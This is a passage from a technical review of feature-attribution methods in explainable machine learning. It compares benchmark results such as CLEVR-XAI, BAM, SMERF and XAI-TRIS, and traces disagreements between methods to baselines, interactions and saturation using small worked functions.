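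| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on pixels | 0.001 | 0 |

The chance levels for text are based on an assumed length of about 44 words per item, because 11 words were about a quarter of the average length. At that length, a rank agreement just under 0.1 is poor but still several times the chance level.

Agreement on the image data ranges from near-perfect to none, which the paper attributes to the difference between segments and pixels. But the two comparisons also involve different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients measure different quantities. Running SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the same segments would show how much of the gap comes from resolution.

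## What comparisons with known relevant inputs have found

Many comparisons of explanation methods, though not *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, use data whose relevant inputs the researchers knew. These comparisons produced conflicting rankings. Grad-CAM, for example, ranked near the top in one and at the bottom in another. Most of the conflicts have identifiable causes.

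### When every input contributes

The sea-temperature data of Mamalakis and colleagues come closest to a clean dataset. Each input is an artificial map of how far temperatures differ from normal for the season. The maps are random, but temperatures at different places are correlated as they are in real monthly observations. The target is the sum of 458 terms, one for each point on the map. Each term is a function of the value at its point, made of six straight segments with random slopes, and neighbouring points have similar functions. Every function is zero when its input is zero, so with a baseline of zero, a point's known contribution is its term.

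Mamalakis and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps and explained its predictions for another 100,000. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and basic LRP had average correlations of about 0.8 with the known contributions. The gradient and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero.

Even a gradient that gave every slope correctly would have an average correlation of about zero with the contributions, so the zero result does not show that the gradient was inaccurate. A point's contribution is roughly its slope times its temperature difference, and that difference is positive as often as negative. A point with a steep upward slope therefore raises the target in half of the maps and lowers it in the other half. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the gradient may be a good measure of sensitivity, but their benchmark did not test this.

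The success of the other four methods is also less informative than it looks. Gradient times input and basic LRP are equivalent on this ReLU network. Integrated gradients and occlusion would have scored 1 if the network had learned the additive function perfectly, so occlusion must have fallen short because of the network's errors. These errors may also have hidden the disadvantage that gradient times input should have on nonlinear functions.

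The benchmark did expose a problem with alpha-beta LRP when α = 1 and β = 0. In one example the target was positive and the Atlantic contributed negatively, but the heatmap showed the whole Atlantic as positive. In another example the prediction was negative, and no point got a positive score. The rule passes the sign of the output back to every feature, so it can never show evidence on both sides. Users might still expect it to highlight only the features that support the output. A small network shows why it doesn't:

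f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₂)

At the input (3, 1), the output is 4 − 2 = 2. Setting x₂ to zero would raise it to 3, so x₂ contributes −1. With α = 1, the rule sends all the relevance through the first ReLU and divides it in proportion to that ReLU's inputs, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets 0.5. The rule therefore gives x₂ positive relevance even though x₂ lowers the output. This can't happen in a linear model, where each feature has only one path to the output, and Mamalakis and colleagues did not see it in the linear model they explained.

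### Finding the object that a question is about

Arras and colleagues tested a larger set of methods on a very different task, answering questions about images. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, has 10,000 computer-generated images, each showing 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface. It includes 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex questions that may involve several. The network combines convolutional layers for the image with an LSTM for the question, and answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

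These are the average results for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The first column gives the share of the attribution that fell on the object the question was about, and the second gives the share that fell on any object. The third gives the rank accuracy for the object the question was about.

| Method | Share on the right object | Share on any object | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
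| LRP, mainly with α = 1 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

LRP also scored highest on the complex questions. Under the strictest definition of relevant objects, it put 0.82 of its attribution on them, compared with 0.67 for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients rarely highlighted the background, but it put about a quarter of its attribution on the wrong objects.

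Some of that quarter may be correct. High accuracy shows that the network finds the right object, but other objects may still affect its output. For instance, a metal cube elsewhere in the scene might slightly raise the score for "metal". Arras and colleagues checked their assumption with questions about colour, which can be answered only by looking at the object in question, and the results barely changed. This supports using the mask to locate the main evidence, but does not show how much the rest of the image affects the output.

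Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. The integrated gradients result of 0.71 used a grey baseline, the average colour of the training images. With a black baseline, the usual default, the share of attribution on the right object fell to 0.27, lower than the plain gradient's. The grey surface differs from black, so the method can attribute part of the output to it. This may correctly describe what changed relative to a black image, but it is a poor way to find the object.

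SmoothGrad did best with 300 samples and a noise level of 5%. With the settings its inventors recommend, it would have scored at least 0.10 lower and been little better than the gradient.

The results also depended on object size. When Arras and colleagues kept only questions about large, clearly visible objects, the gradient's share rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and LRP's from 0.85 to 0.91, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.09. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, which suggests that its coarse grid was one reason for its poor result.

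### Planting evidence in photographs

A mask marks where the evidence is, but the network may use something else. Two groups of researchers tried to control what their networks used. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images covering ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

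Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is no better than guessing, and raised the scene network's accuracy slightly, from 94% to 95.5%. An explanation method should therefore give the pasted object more credit in the object network than in the scene network.

Grad-CAM showed this difference more clearly than any other heatmap method. TCAV, which scores human-chosen concepts rather than pixels, did slightly better. In a related test, Yang and Kim trained networks to classify scenes, varying the number of scene types that included a dog from one to all ten. The dog helps identify the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests, but not if it appears in every scene type. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell as the dog became less useful for classification. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible throughout.

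Two further tests used one network at a time. In the first, on the scene network, a pasted object should score lower than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the gradient got this right most often. In the second, Yang and Kim added a dog-like pattern that they had adjusted until the network's output stayed almost the same. In over 80% of the images, most methods gave the region a much higher score once the pattern was there. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the gradient.

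I think this last result exaggerates the errors.

A pattern can leave the output unchanged because its parts cancel. In the suppressor model f = x₁ − x₂, adding 3 to both features doesn't change the output, and the correct contributions of the added amounts are 3 and −3. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so they would have counted the 3 as a false alarm. A fairer test would add up the signed scores in the region and check that the total stays the same.

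Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a scene classifier can always rely on the scenery alone, so a dog that appears only in bamboo forests need not receive credit. Yang and Kim's own check partly answers this. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%, so the network did use it. But the network still recognised most of the forests without the dog, and the check does not show how much credit the dog deserves in any one image.

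Zhou and colleagues took photographs of similar bird species, gave each photograph one of two labels at random, and altered only the photographs with one of the labels. They added a watermark, blur or noise, or changed the brightness or hue. Because the labels were unrelated to the birds, a network could exceed 50% accuracy only by detecting the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 had an accuracy above 95%, and nearly all the attribution for these networks should fall on the altered region.

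None of the five methods tested (SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME) came consistently close to a perfect result. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image. Random scores would place 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to perfect. SHAP also found watermarks more reliably when they were easier to see, but people most need help finding the ones they would miss.

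Missing watermarks were harder for the methods than visible ones. A network can correctly classify a photograph by the absence of a watermark in one corner. The empty corner is then relevant, but a method that works by hiding parts of the image has no watermark there to hide. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted the corner as relevant in every photograph, with or without the watermark. The same issue arises in clean data whenever 0 stands for both "absent" and "no".

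In a test on text, Zhou and colleagues again assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" in beer reviews to "the" for one label and to "a" for the other. The network was over 97% accurate. They then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the network's summary of the review. Some researchers read these weights as explanations. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, and their average share over eleven training runs was 10.3%. One likely reason for the low share is that the network passed the text through an LSTM before applying attention, so the LSTM's output at the word "beer" could carry information about the article before it. A low weight on "the" therefore doesn't show that the network ignored it.

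Removing evidence from a photograph usually leaves an odd-looking hole. *FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids this by using 50 species of computer-generated birds, each with a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail. An experimenter can render the same bird without one part and see whether the model's output changes. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one never produces another valid species. Scoring whole parts also matches how people describe birds better than scoring pixels does, but it cannot reveal errors within a part.

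### Rules that combine several objects

In most of these tests, one region was enough to determine the answer. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, also tested networks that had to combine several regions. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses black 64 × 64 images containing up to three white objects in random positions: the letter A or B, a large box and a small box. These objects can appear in twelve combinations. Kim and colleagues trained networks to follow seven rules and checked that each network was almost perfectly accurate on every combination its rule covered, so the networks very likely followed the intended rules.

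In one of the two simple rules, the output depended only on the large box, and in the other, only on the letter. A method passed if it put more than half of its attribution on the relevant object. Most methods did so on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT passed on every combination that included both relevant and irrelevant objects. As more irrelevant objects appeared, all methods shifted some attribution to them, even though the rule stayed the same.

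The other five rules involved more than one object, and every method's average score fell. Epsilon LRP was the only method to pass on all of these combinations for any of the five rules, and it did so for just one, the rule that the output is 1 when both boxes are present. The heatmaps from integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network was following. Two larger networks gave similar results, and using photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds made the scores worse.

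Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods have serious limitations. That is fair for the simple rules and for the rule about the two boxes, because the letter never affects the output there. It is less clear for the four conditional rules. One of these works as follows:

- If the small box is present, the output is 1 with the large box and 0 without it.
- If the small box is absent, the output is 0 for the letter A and 1 for the letter B.

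When an image contains the small box and a B, the output is 0 and would be 0 with any other letter, so the known answer gives the letter no credit. But without the small box, the B would have made the output 1. The rule does not cover an empty image, so the network could return anything for it. If it returns 0.5, the exact Shapley values against that baseline are −0.75 for the small box and 0.25 for the letter. If it returns 0, the exact values are −0.5 and 0.5, and they would fail the test.

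The known answer in SMERF therefore describes which objects matter while the others stay in place. Shapley values also account for what each object would have done if others had been missing. Both approaches are reasonable, but a benchmark that uses only one will mark some correct answers as wrong. The same problem arises with clean data that has interactions, such as majority votes and parity.

### Backgrounds that help the network

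*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) made the background harder to ignore. Each image contains a T-like shape, an L-like shape, or both, each made of four blocks. In the simplest task, each shape has a fixed place, and the network has to tell which one is present. The other tasks multiply the shape into the background instead of adding it, move and rotate the shapes, or use the XOR rule. In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. Each is either brighter or darker than its surroundings, and the class depends on whether the two match in this way.

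Clark and colleagues compared 16 methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. The image background was independent noise, smooth noise or a photograph. They also included four "explanations" that don't use the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

No method was clearly best, because results varied so much between tasks and networks. Most methods did worse on smooth noise than on independent noise. On smooth noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all of them in the XOR task and in the task where the shapes moved around. PatternAttribution and the closely related PatternNet, both designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the simplest task and best of all on XOR. They did worse when the shapes moved, because they learn a fixed pattern from the training data.

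The edge detector succeeded because smooth noise has few sharp edges, so almost all the edges in the image belong to the shapes. Its success also shows a weakness of any score that checks only location, because an edge detector makes no use of the network and so cannot explain it faithfully. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the moving shapes stood out unusually clearly, because they had to make the shapes bright enough for the networks to learn the task.

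The drop in scores on smooth noise depends partly on the definition of relevance. Neighbouring pixels share the same noise, so background pixels can act as suppressors, and Clark and colleagues require an explanation to give suppressors no credit. One would have to change those pixels and measure the effect on the output to tell how much of the drop comes from errors in the explanations and how much from explanations that describe the network accurately.

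The same caution applies to their finding that networks with similar accuracy got very different heatmaps. Two networks can solve the same task using different pixels, and faithful heatmaps should then differ. Clark and colleagues worry that the heatmaps will mislead users, and they certainly could mislead those who take them as facts about the data.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of a network from the final convolutional layer to the output, while gradient-based methods go back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) argue in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that this makes Grad-CAM's task easier. They compared methods at the input, a middle layer and the final convolutional layer of the same networks.

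Each image is a 2 × 2 grid of photographs from different classes, all of which the network had recognised with at least 99% confidence. When explaining one class, a method should put its positive scores on the photograph of that class. A method that spread them evenly over the grid would put 25% there.

The gradient-based methods did little better than this at the input, while Grad-CAM did well at its usual layer. But when Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at the final layer, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did poorly at the early layers, so much of its apparent advantage had come from the choice of layer.

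A high score on these grids still doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful, because the network takes all four photographs as input and may use evidence from one photograph to score the class shown in another. For example, a dog in one corner can raise the score for a different breed in the opposite corner. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which each class score is connected to only one photograph, so any credit a heatmap gives to the other three is certainly wrong.

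Gradient-based methods were almost perfect in this version, since the slope for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Grad-CAM did worse than before. The grids now had two photographs of the same class, and it highlighted both, although only one could affect the output. This happened because Grad-CAM averages slopes over the whole image. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at both photographs, and the slope is 1 at the connected one and 0 at the other. The average slope is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives each photograph a score of 1. Multiplying the value by the slope at each position gives the correct scores, 2 and 0.

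Rao and colleagues also found that blurring pixel-level maps, so that nearby positive and negative values cancel, improves them. In one network, blurred maps from integrated gradients were better than Grad-CAM's at locating the right photograph, even though they still explained the whole network. Blurring also brought the two methods into closer agreement about which grids were easy or hard, raising the rank correlation of their results from 0.34 to 0.80. Differences in resolution may therefore cause most of the disagreement between a speckled map and a smooth one.

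The same technique improved gradient times input in the network VGG11 but not in ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values inside a network and can flip their signs. When they added it to VGG11, the improvement disappeared. A ranking of methods can therefore change because of a network detail unrelated to what the network is supposed to recognise.

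### Why the rankings conflict

Here are the main results side by side:

| Test | What should get credit | Best | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea temperatures | Every point, with the right sign and relative size | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, basic LRP | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| CLEVR-XAI | The object in the question | LRP with α = 1 | Grad-CAM, deconvolution |
| BAM | The pasted object, in the network that needs it | Grad-CAM among heatmaps; gradient also strong on two of three scores | Guided backpropagation changed least between networks |
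| Altered bird photographs | The altered region | SHAP | The other four methods |
| SMERF, simple rules | The one object that decides | A version of DeepLIFT | Gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution, guided backpropagation |
| XAI-TRIS | The pixels of the shapes | Depends on task and network | Depends on task and network |
| Photograph grids, final layer | The photograph of the right class | Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and gradient times input about equal | RISE, which hides random parts of the image |

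The results conflict most over Grad-CAM. BAM favours it in two ways. The pasted objects are large, a third to a half the size of the scene, so a coarse grid is good enough. BAM also compares the average score of the same region between two networks or two images, which doesn't depend on fine detail. In CLEVR-XAI, many of the objects are small and the network has to choose among several similar ones. Averaging slopes over the image loses information about which one it chose, as it did with the two photographs of the same class. Grad-CAM can therefore be good at detecting whether a network uses dogs even if it is bad at identifying which dog the network used.

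The ranking of the two versions of LRP reverses between the two benchmarks for a different reason. In the sea-temperature data, basic LRP was among the best methods, and LRP with α = 1 did worse because it cannot represent negative contributions. In CLEVR-XAI, LRP with α = 1 performed best, and epsilon LRP, which is nearly the same as basic LRP when ε is tiny, performed very poorly when Arras and colleagues used it in every layer. CLEVR-XAI scores only the location of the evidence, so losing the sign does not lower a method's score. The networks also differ, and passing only positive relevance back through convolutional layers gives less noisy maps.

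The gradient's results depend on whether a test measures contributions. It looked useless on sea temperatures, where even a perfect gradient would have failed. In BAM, it was one of the two methods least likely to highlight an object that made no difference. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's brightness, so a bright object can get a high score just because it is present, a problem the plain gradient doesn't have. But in CLEVR-XAI and SMERF, where the background is plain and the task is to find an object, the gradient did much worse than LRP and integrated gradients. Benchmarks with similar tasks and scores tend to agree.

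Guided backpropagation is harder to judge. It ranked near the middle in CLEVR-XAI, and about four-fifths of the attribution it gave to objects went to the right one, so its maps did depend on the question. In BAM, however, its maps hardly differed between networks that had learned different things. It tends to highlight the edges of whatever is in the picture, and nearly all the edges in CLEVR-XAI belong to objects. But edges can't fully explain its CLEVR-XAI result, because highlighting them would not by itself pick out the right object.

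Arras and colleagues point out that their results also contradict tests in which experimenters replace a network's weights with random numbers. Grad-CAM and the gradient passed those tests and guided backpropagation failed, almost the reverse of their order in CLEVR-XAI. Arras and colleagues blame the tests for studying a different network from the one that made the prediction. Experiments on simple tasks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) suggest that some of the failures may come from the tasks the testers chose. But the two kinds of test can conflict even if both are sound, because a method that responds to the weights can still highlight the wrong object.

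For someone with clean data, the sea-temperature benchmark is the most relevant of these because it is the only one that checks the sign and relative size of every feature's contribution. But it has no interactions between features, which are what make the leading methods differ. SMERF has interactions, but under its masks, only one way of dividing the credit counts as correct. A comparison on majority votes or parity would fill this gap if it used a separate known answer for each quantity.

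### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The rankings in the table date from 2019 to 2023 and come from linear models, fully connected networks and convolutional networks, so they are a poor basis for choosing a method for a transformer in 2026. More recent benchmarks have put more effort into defining the correct answer.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic dataset with a model whose formula is known, so experimenters don't have to guess what a model learned in training. It derives the correct scores for each model relative to a stated baseline. These scores suit integrated gradients and Shapley values, but not the gradient, which has no baseline. Users can also change the number of features.

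*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a feature's importance by intervention. It focuses on methods that need only a model's outputs, and notes that many of these also estimate a feature's effect by intervention. This definition is easy to apply to any model, but it may favour methods that carry out nearly the same intervention. A high score would then show that a method had estimated this quantity well, but would show little about whether the quantity was the right one for the user.

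*AGOP-IxG* (2026) proposes a modified form of gradient times input for tabular data and tests it in a controlled benchmark, where no method was best under all conditions. The paper recommends that automated modelling systems let users choose the explanation method and show them how accurate each one has been, instead of building in a single default.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers test their chosen explanation method before using it on the real model. Developers can train a similar model on data altered so that the model has to use certain features, then check whether the method finds them. This takes one extra training run and tests the method on the developers' own kind of data and network, where a published ranking may not hold.

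## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

For each common cause of disagreement between explanation methods, there is a change that should make the disagreement vanish if that cause is responsible, so an experimenter can test the causes in order:

| Step | Possible cause | Change that should remove the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The methods answer different questions | Convert both sets of scores to the same quantity, for the same output |
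| 2 | The methods use different baselines | Recalculate both with one baseline and one way of removing features |
| 3 | Features interact, or the output has levelled off | Score interacting features as a group; explain an input where the output is still rising |
| 4 | One method depends on the network's wiring | Switch to a method that depends only on the function |
| 5 | Sampling noise or smoothing | Use more samples; smooth less |

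Steps 1 and 2 come first because the methods' definitions are often enough to complete them. Each change should stay in place during the later steps, since several causes can act at once. If a method samples at random, it is worth running it twice before starting, because its results will rarely match another method's more closely than its two runs match each other.

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices built into the methods: the definition of an absent feature, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the set of altered inputs that counts as local, and the rule for passing a quantity back through the network. The definition of absence and the reference input belong to step 2, and the propagation rule belongs to step 4. The path and the altered inputs matter mainly in step 3, because they make no difference on a linear model once the reference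 input is fixed.

If a change removes a disagreement between explanation methods, it identifies the cause. However, *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, points out that methods in high agreement can still be "jointly wrong".

### Two functions that divide the methods

Two small functions show how methods can still disagree after steps 1 and 2. In both, the baseline is zero and every method is meant to measure contribution.

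The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its inputs. For example, a baker with enough flour for two loaves and enough yeast for one can bake min(2, 1) = 1 loaf. Adding a little flour doesn't change the output, but adding a little yeast increases it, so the gradient is (0, 1) and gradient times input is also (0, 1). Integrated gradients gives (0, 1) too, because the straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) always has twice as much flour as yeast, so yeast limits the output along the whole path. Occlusion gives (1, 1), because removing either ingredient reduces the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because whichever ingredient is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is second in half of the orders.

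The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) gives the amount of water in a one-litre jug after two people pour in x₁ and x₂ litres. Suppose each pours one litre. Gradient times input gives (0, 0) because the jug is overflowing, so a little more or less from either person changes nothing. Occlusion also gives (0, 0), since either person's litre fills the jug without the other's. Integrated gradients follows the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both pour at the same rate and the jug is full once each has added 0.5, so it gives (0.5, 0.5). Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5), because whoever pours first fills the jug and each person goes first in one of the two orders.

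| Method | min(x₁, x₂) at (2, 1) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated gradients matches gradient times input in the first column and Shapley values in the second, so measuring agreement on only one of the two functions would give a misleading picture of which methods are alike. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, discuss the first function at the input (1, 3), where their method gives all the credit to the limiting feature and Shapley values split it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

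### Steps 1 and 2: the question and the baseline

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value minus its baseline converts a gradient into a contribution. On a linear model, this removes the disagreement completely. On other models, it removes the part caused by the methods measuring different quantities and leaves the rest for the later steps. *GRANITE* builds this step into its definition of disagreement, counting differences between two explanations only when the explanations share a scope (one prediction or the whole model) and a unit (single features or groups).

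Baselines are harder to spot because some are built into the method, like the zero baseline in gradient times input and basic LRP. Koenen and Wright separate such methods from two other groups. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose a baseline, while expected gradients and DeepSHAP (a version of DeepLIFT) average over many baselines drawn from the data.

In an additive model, a disagreement caused by different baselines is recognisable because changing the baseline shifts each feature's score by the same amount for every input. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, and the features have means of 0 and 2. For the input (1, 2), the contributions are (1, 2) against a baseline of zero and (1, 0) against the means, so the ranking of the two features reverses. For the input (1, 3), they are (1, 3) and (1, 1). The score for x₂ drops by 2 both times. Such shifts can change the ranking of features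 within an input, but each feature's scores under the two baselines remain perfectly correlated across inputs.

Koenen and Wright found this pattern in the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which Krishna and colleagues had also used. Rank measures showed the familiar disagreement. But when Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores across defendants, most methods other than the plain gradients agreed closely.

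They also, in effect, tested step 2. They generated data from 12 features with equal, additive effects, trained networks on it 200 times, and varied how they scaled the features. Subtracting each feature's mean makes its new mean zero, so a baseline of zero and a baseline of the mean are the same. With this scaling, most of the contribution methods agreed with one another and with the true effects, although gradient times input and LRP still did worse on non-linear effects. Without it, methods with a baseline of zero became less accurate and less stable as the effects grew more complicated, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT recovered when given the mean as their baseline. Gradients and alpha-beta LRP differed from the other methods under every scaling, because gradients measure a different quantity and alpha-beta LRP weights positive and negative relevance differently.

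The gradients did poorly on this test but were useful in another simulation, where the task was to pick out the 10 of 20 features that affected the target. For linear effects they did this almost perfectly, even though their correlation with the contributions in the earlier tests had been around zero.

Two methods can also use the same reference data but remove features differently. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work out when this matters. If the features are independent, filling in missing ones conditionally or interventionally gives the same result. If the model is linear, the interventional average is the same as a single baseline at the mean. When features are correlated, the conditional and interventional results can differ greatly. They fitted a model to data with four features,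 one of which had no effect on the target. At a correlation of 0.9 between features, the conditional approach gave the irrelevant feature as large an individual effect as the other three, because its value is highly informative about theirs. Building a clean dataset with independent features removes this source of disagreement.

### Step 3: interactions

An interaction is the joint effect of features minus the sum of their separate effects. In the baking example, flour and yeast each give 0 alone and 1 together, so the interaction is 1. With the jug, each litre gives 1 alone and both together also give 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

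Fumagalli and colleagues show that many methods differ only in how much of the interaction they count. A pure effect leaves it out, Shapley values divide it equally among the features involved, and occlusion gives each of those features the whole of it. This accounts for the occlusion and Shapley rows of the table above:

| Score for each feature | min(x₁, x₂) at (2, 1) | min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) |
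|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value: pure effect plus half the interaction | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Occlusion: pure effect plus all of it | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Shapley values are the same for both functions, although one requires both features and the other requires only one of them. Occlusion and the pure effect do differ between the functions, in opposite directions. A disagreement between methods can therefore give information about the model that no single method provides.

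Fumagalli and colleagues give a more natural example, using a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", the word "but" has a negative pure effect. Its Shapley value and full effect are positive, because "but" turns "bad" into a concession and introduces "enjoyable". A user who saw only one of these scores would understand only part of the word's role.

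In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) prove that partial dependence plots, SHAP and permutation importance, three popular tools, must agree if the model is additive and all three use the same reference data. When the reference data are the same, any disagreement between them is therefore a sign of interactions. Partial dependence plots show the average output for each value of a feature, and correspond to the pure effect. SHAP corresponds to the equal split. Permutation importance, in the version they use, measures how far the output moves from its average when the feature takes random values, and corresponds to the full effect.

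Their first example is a switch. The model returns x₀ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise, and all features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The importance of each feature over the whole dataset, calculated from their definitions, is:

| Tool | x₀ | x₁ (the switch) | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| SHAP | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Permutation importance | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

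The tools disagree on whether the switch is irrelevant or as important as any other feature. Laberge and colleagues reduce such disagreements by fitting a decision tree that divides the data into regions where the model is nearly additive, and explaining each region separately. Here the tree splits at x₁ = 0.02, almost exactly where the model switches, and the three tools then agree closely.

They tested the approach on six real datasets with random forests and gradient-boosted trees. Shrinking the region also shrinks the scores, which by itself reduces the distance between two explanations. To account for this, they compared their trees with random splits and with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. The ordinary trees shrank the scores most, but the new trees reduced the disagreement more. In a model that predicted bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working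 day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree they fitted on this dataset first split working days from other days.

Laberge and colleagues conclude that these tools are trustworthy only when they agree. This is too strict, because (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) are both correct for the baker once the reader knows what each pair measures. Their remedy also has a drawback on clean data. Inside each region of the switch example, x₁ has a nearly constant effect, so all three tools give it a score close to zero. A reader who looked only at the regional scores would conclude that the feature controlling the whole model was irrelevant. Laberge and colleagues do recommend reporting the tree along with the scores, and the reader needs the tree to see the role of x₁.

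*GRANITE*, also co-written by Laberge, extends this work to correlated features. Its example is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 and x₄ depends on x₃. Over the whole dataset, the pure effect of x₁ is 0 because positive and negative values of x₂ cancel, but its full effect is 3x₁x₂. If the data is split on x₂, both effects are 3x₁ among the cases with x₂ = 1. Splitting on x₃ instead removes the disagreement over x₄ between the conditional and interventional approaches. The split that removes a disagreement identifies its cause, so splitting is a practical way to carry out step 3 on tabular data.

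Grouping features is more practical for images, where a split on a single pixel would mean little. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad score groups of features, such as patches of pixels, and prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreements between explanation methods. If no such interactions remain, a single explanation is the best one by every faithfulness measure they consider. In the baking example, all four methods give the group of flour and yeast a score of 1. But this score no longer shows how much credit each ingredient deserves, which was the original question.

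### Step 3, continued: outputs that level off

Saturation means that the output has stopped responding to a feature that helped to raise it. This can happen even with a single feature. For the function min(1, x) at x = 2, gradient times input is 0, while occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give 1. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) used this weakness of gradients to argue for DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the reference input and so can give a feature a nonzero score even where the gradient is zero.

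The jug combines saturation with an interaction. Gradient times input and occlusion both return (0, 0) for it, but for different reasons, so their agreement in the original table was a coincidence. Gradient times input returns zeros because the slope is zero at that point, and occlusion returns zeros because either litre is enough without the other. Treating the two litres as one group separates these causes, because occlusion then gives the correct total of 1 while gradient times input still gives 0.

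The other test is to scale the input towards the baseline and check whether the methods converge once the output starts to fall. For example, if each person pours only 0.4 litres, the jug is not full and all four methods return (0.4, 0.4). The test does not work for the baker, because the ingredients depend on each other at every scale.

### Which changes each explanation predicts

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a more general account of these differences. It shows that eight methods all approximate the model near the input with a linear function. The methods differ in which altered inputs count as near and in how they measure the approximation's error.

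| Methods | Altered inputs | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | The model's slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | The input plus random noise | The model's outputs |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The whole input scaled towards zero | The model's slopes |
| LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | The input with some features removed | The model's outputs |

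On this account, the baker's three sets of scores predict the effects of different changes. A score predicts how much the output falls if the feature is removed, and a tenth of the score predicts the effect of reducing the feature by 10%.

| Change to (2, 1) | Actual output | Predicted by (0, 1) | Predicted by (1, 1) | Predicted by (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
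| 10% less x₂ | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| No x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

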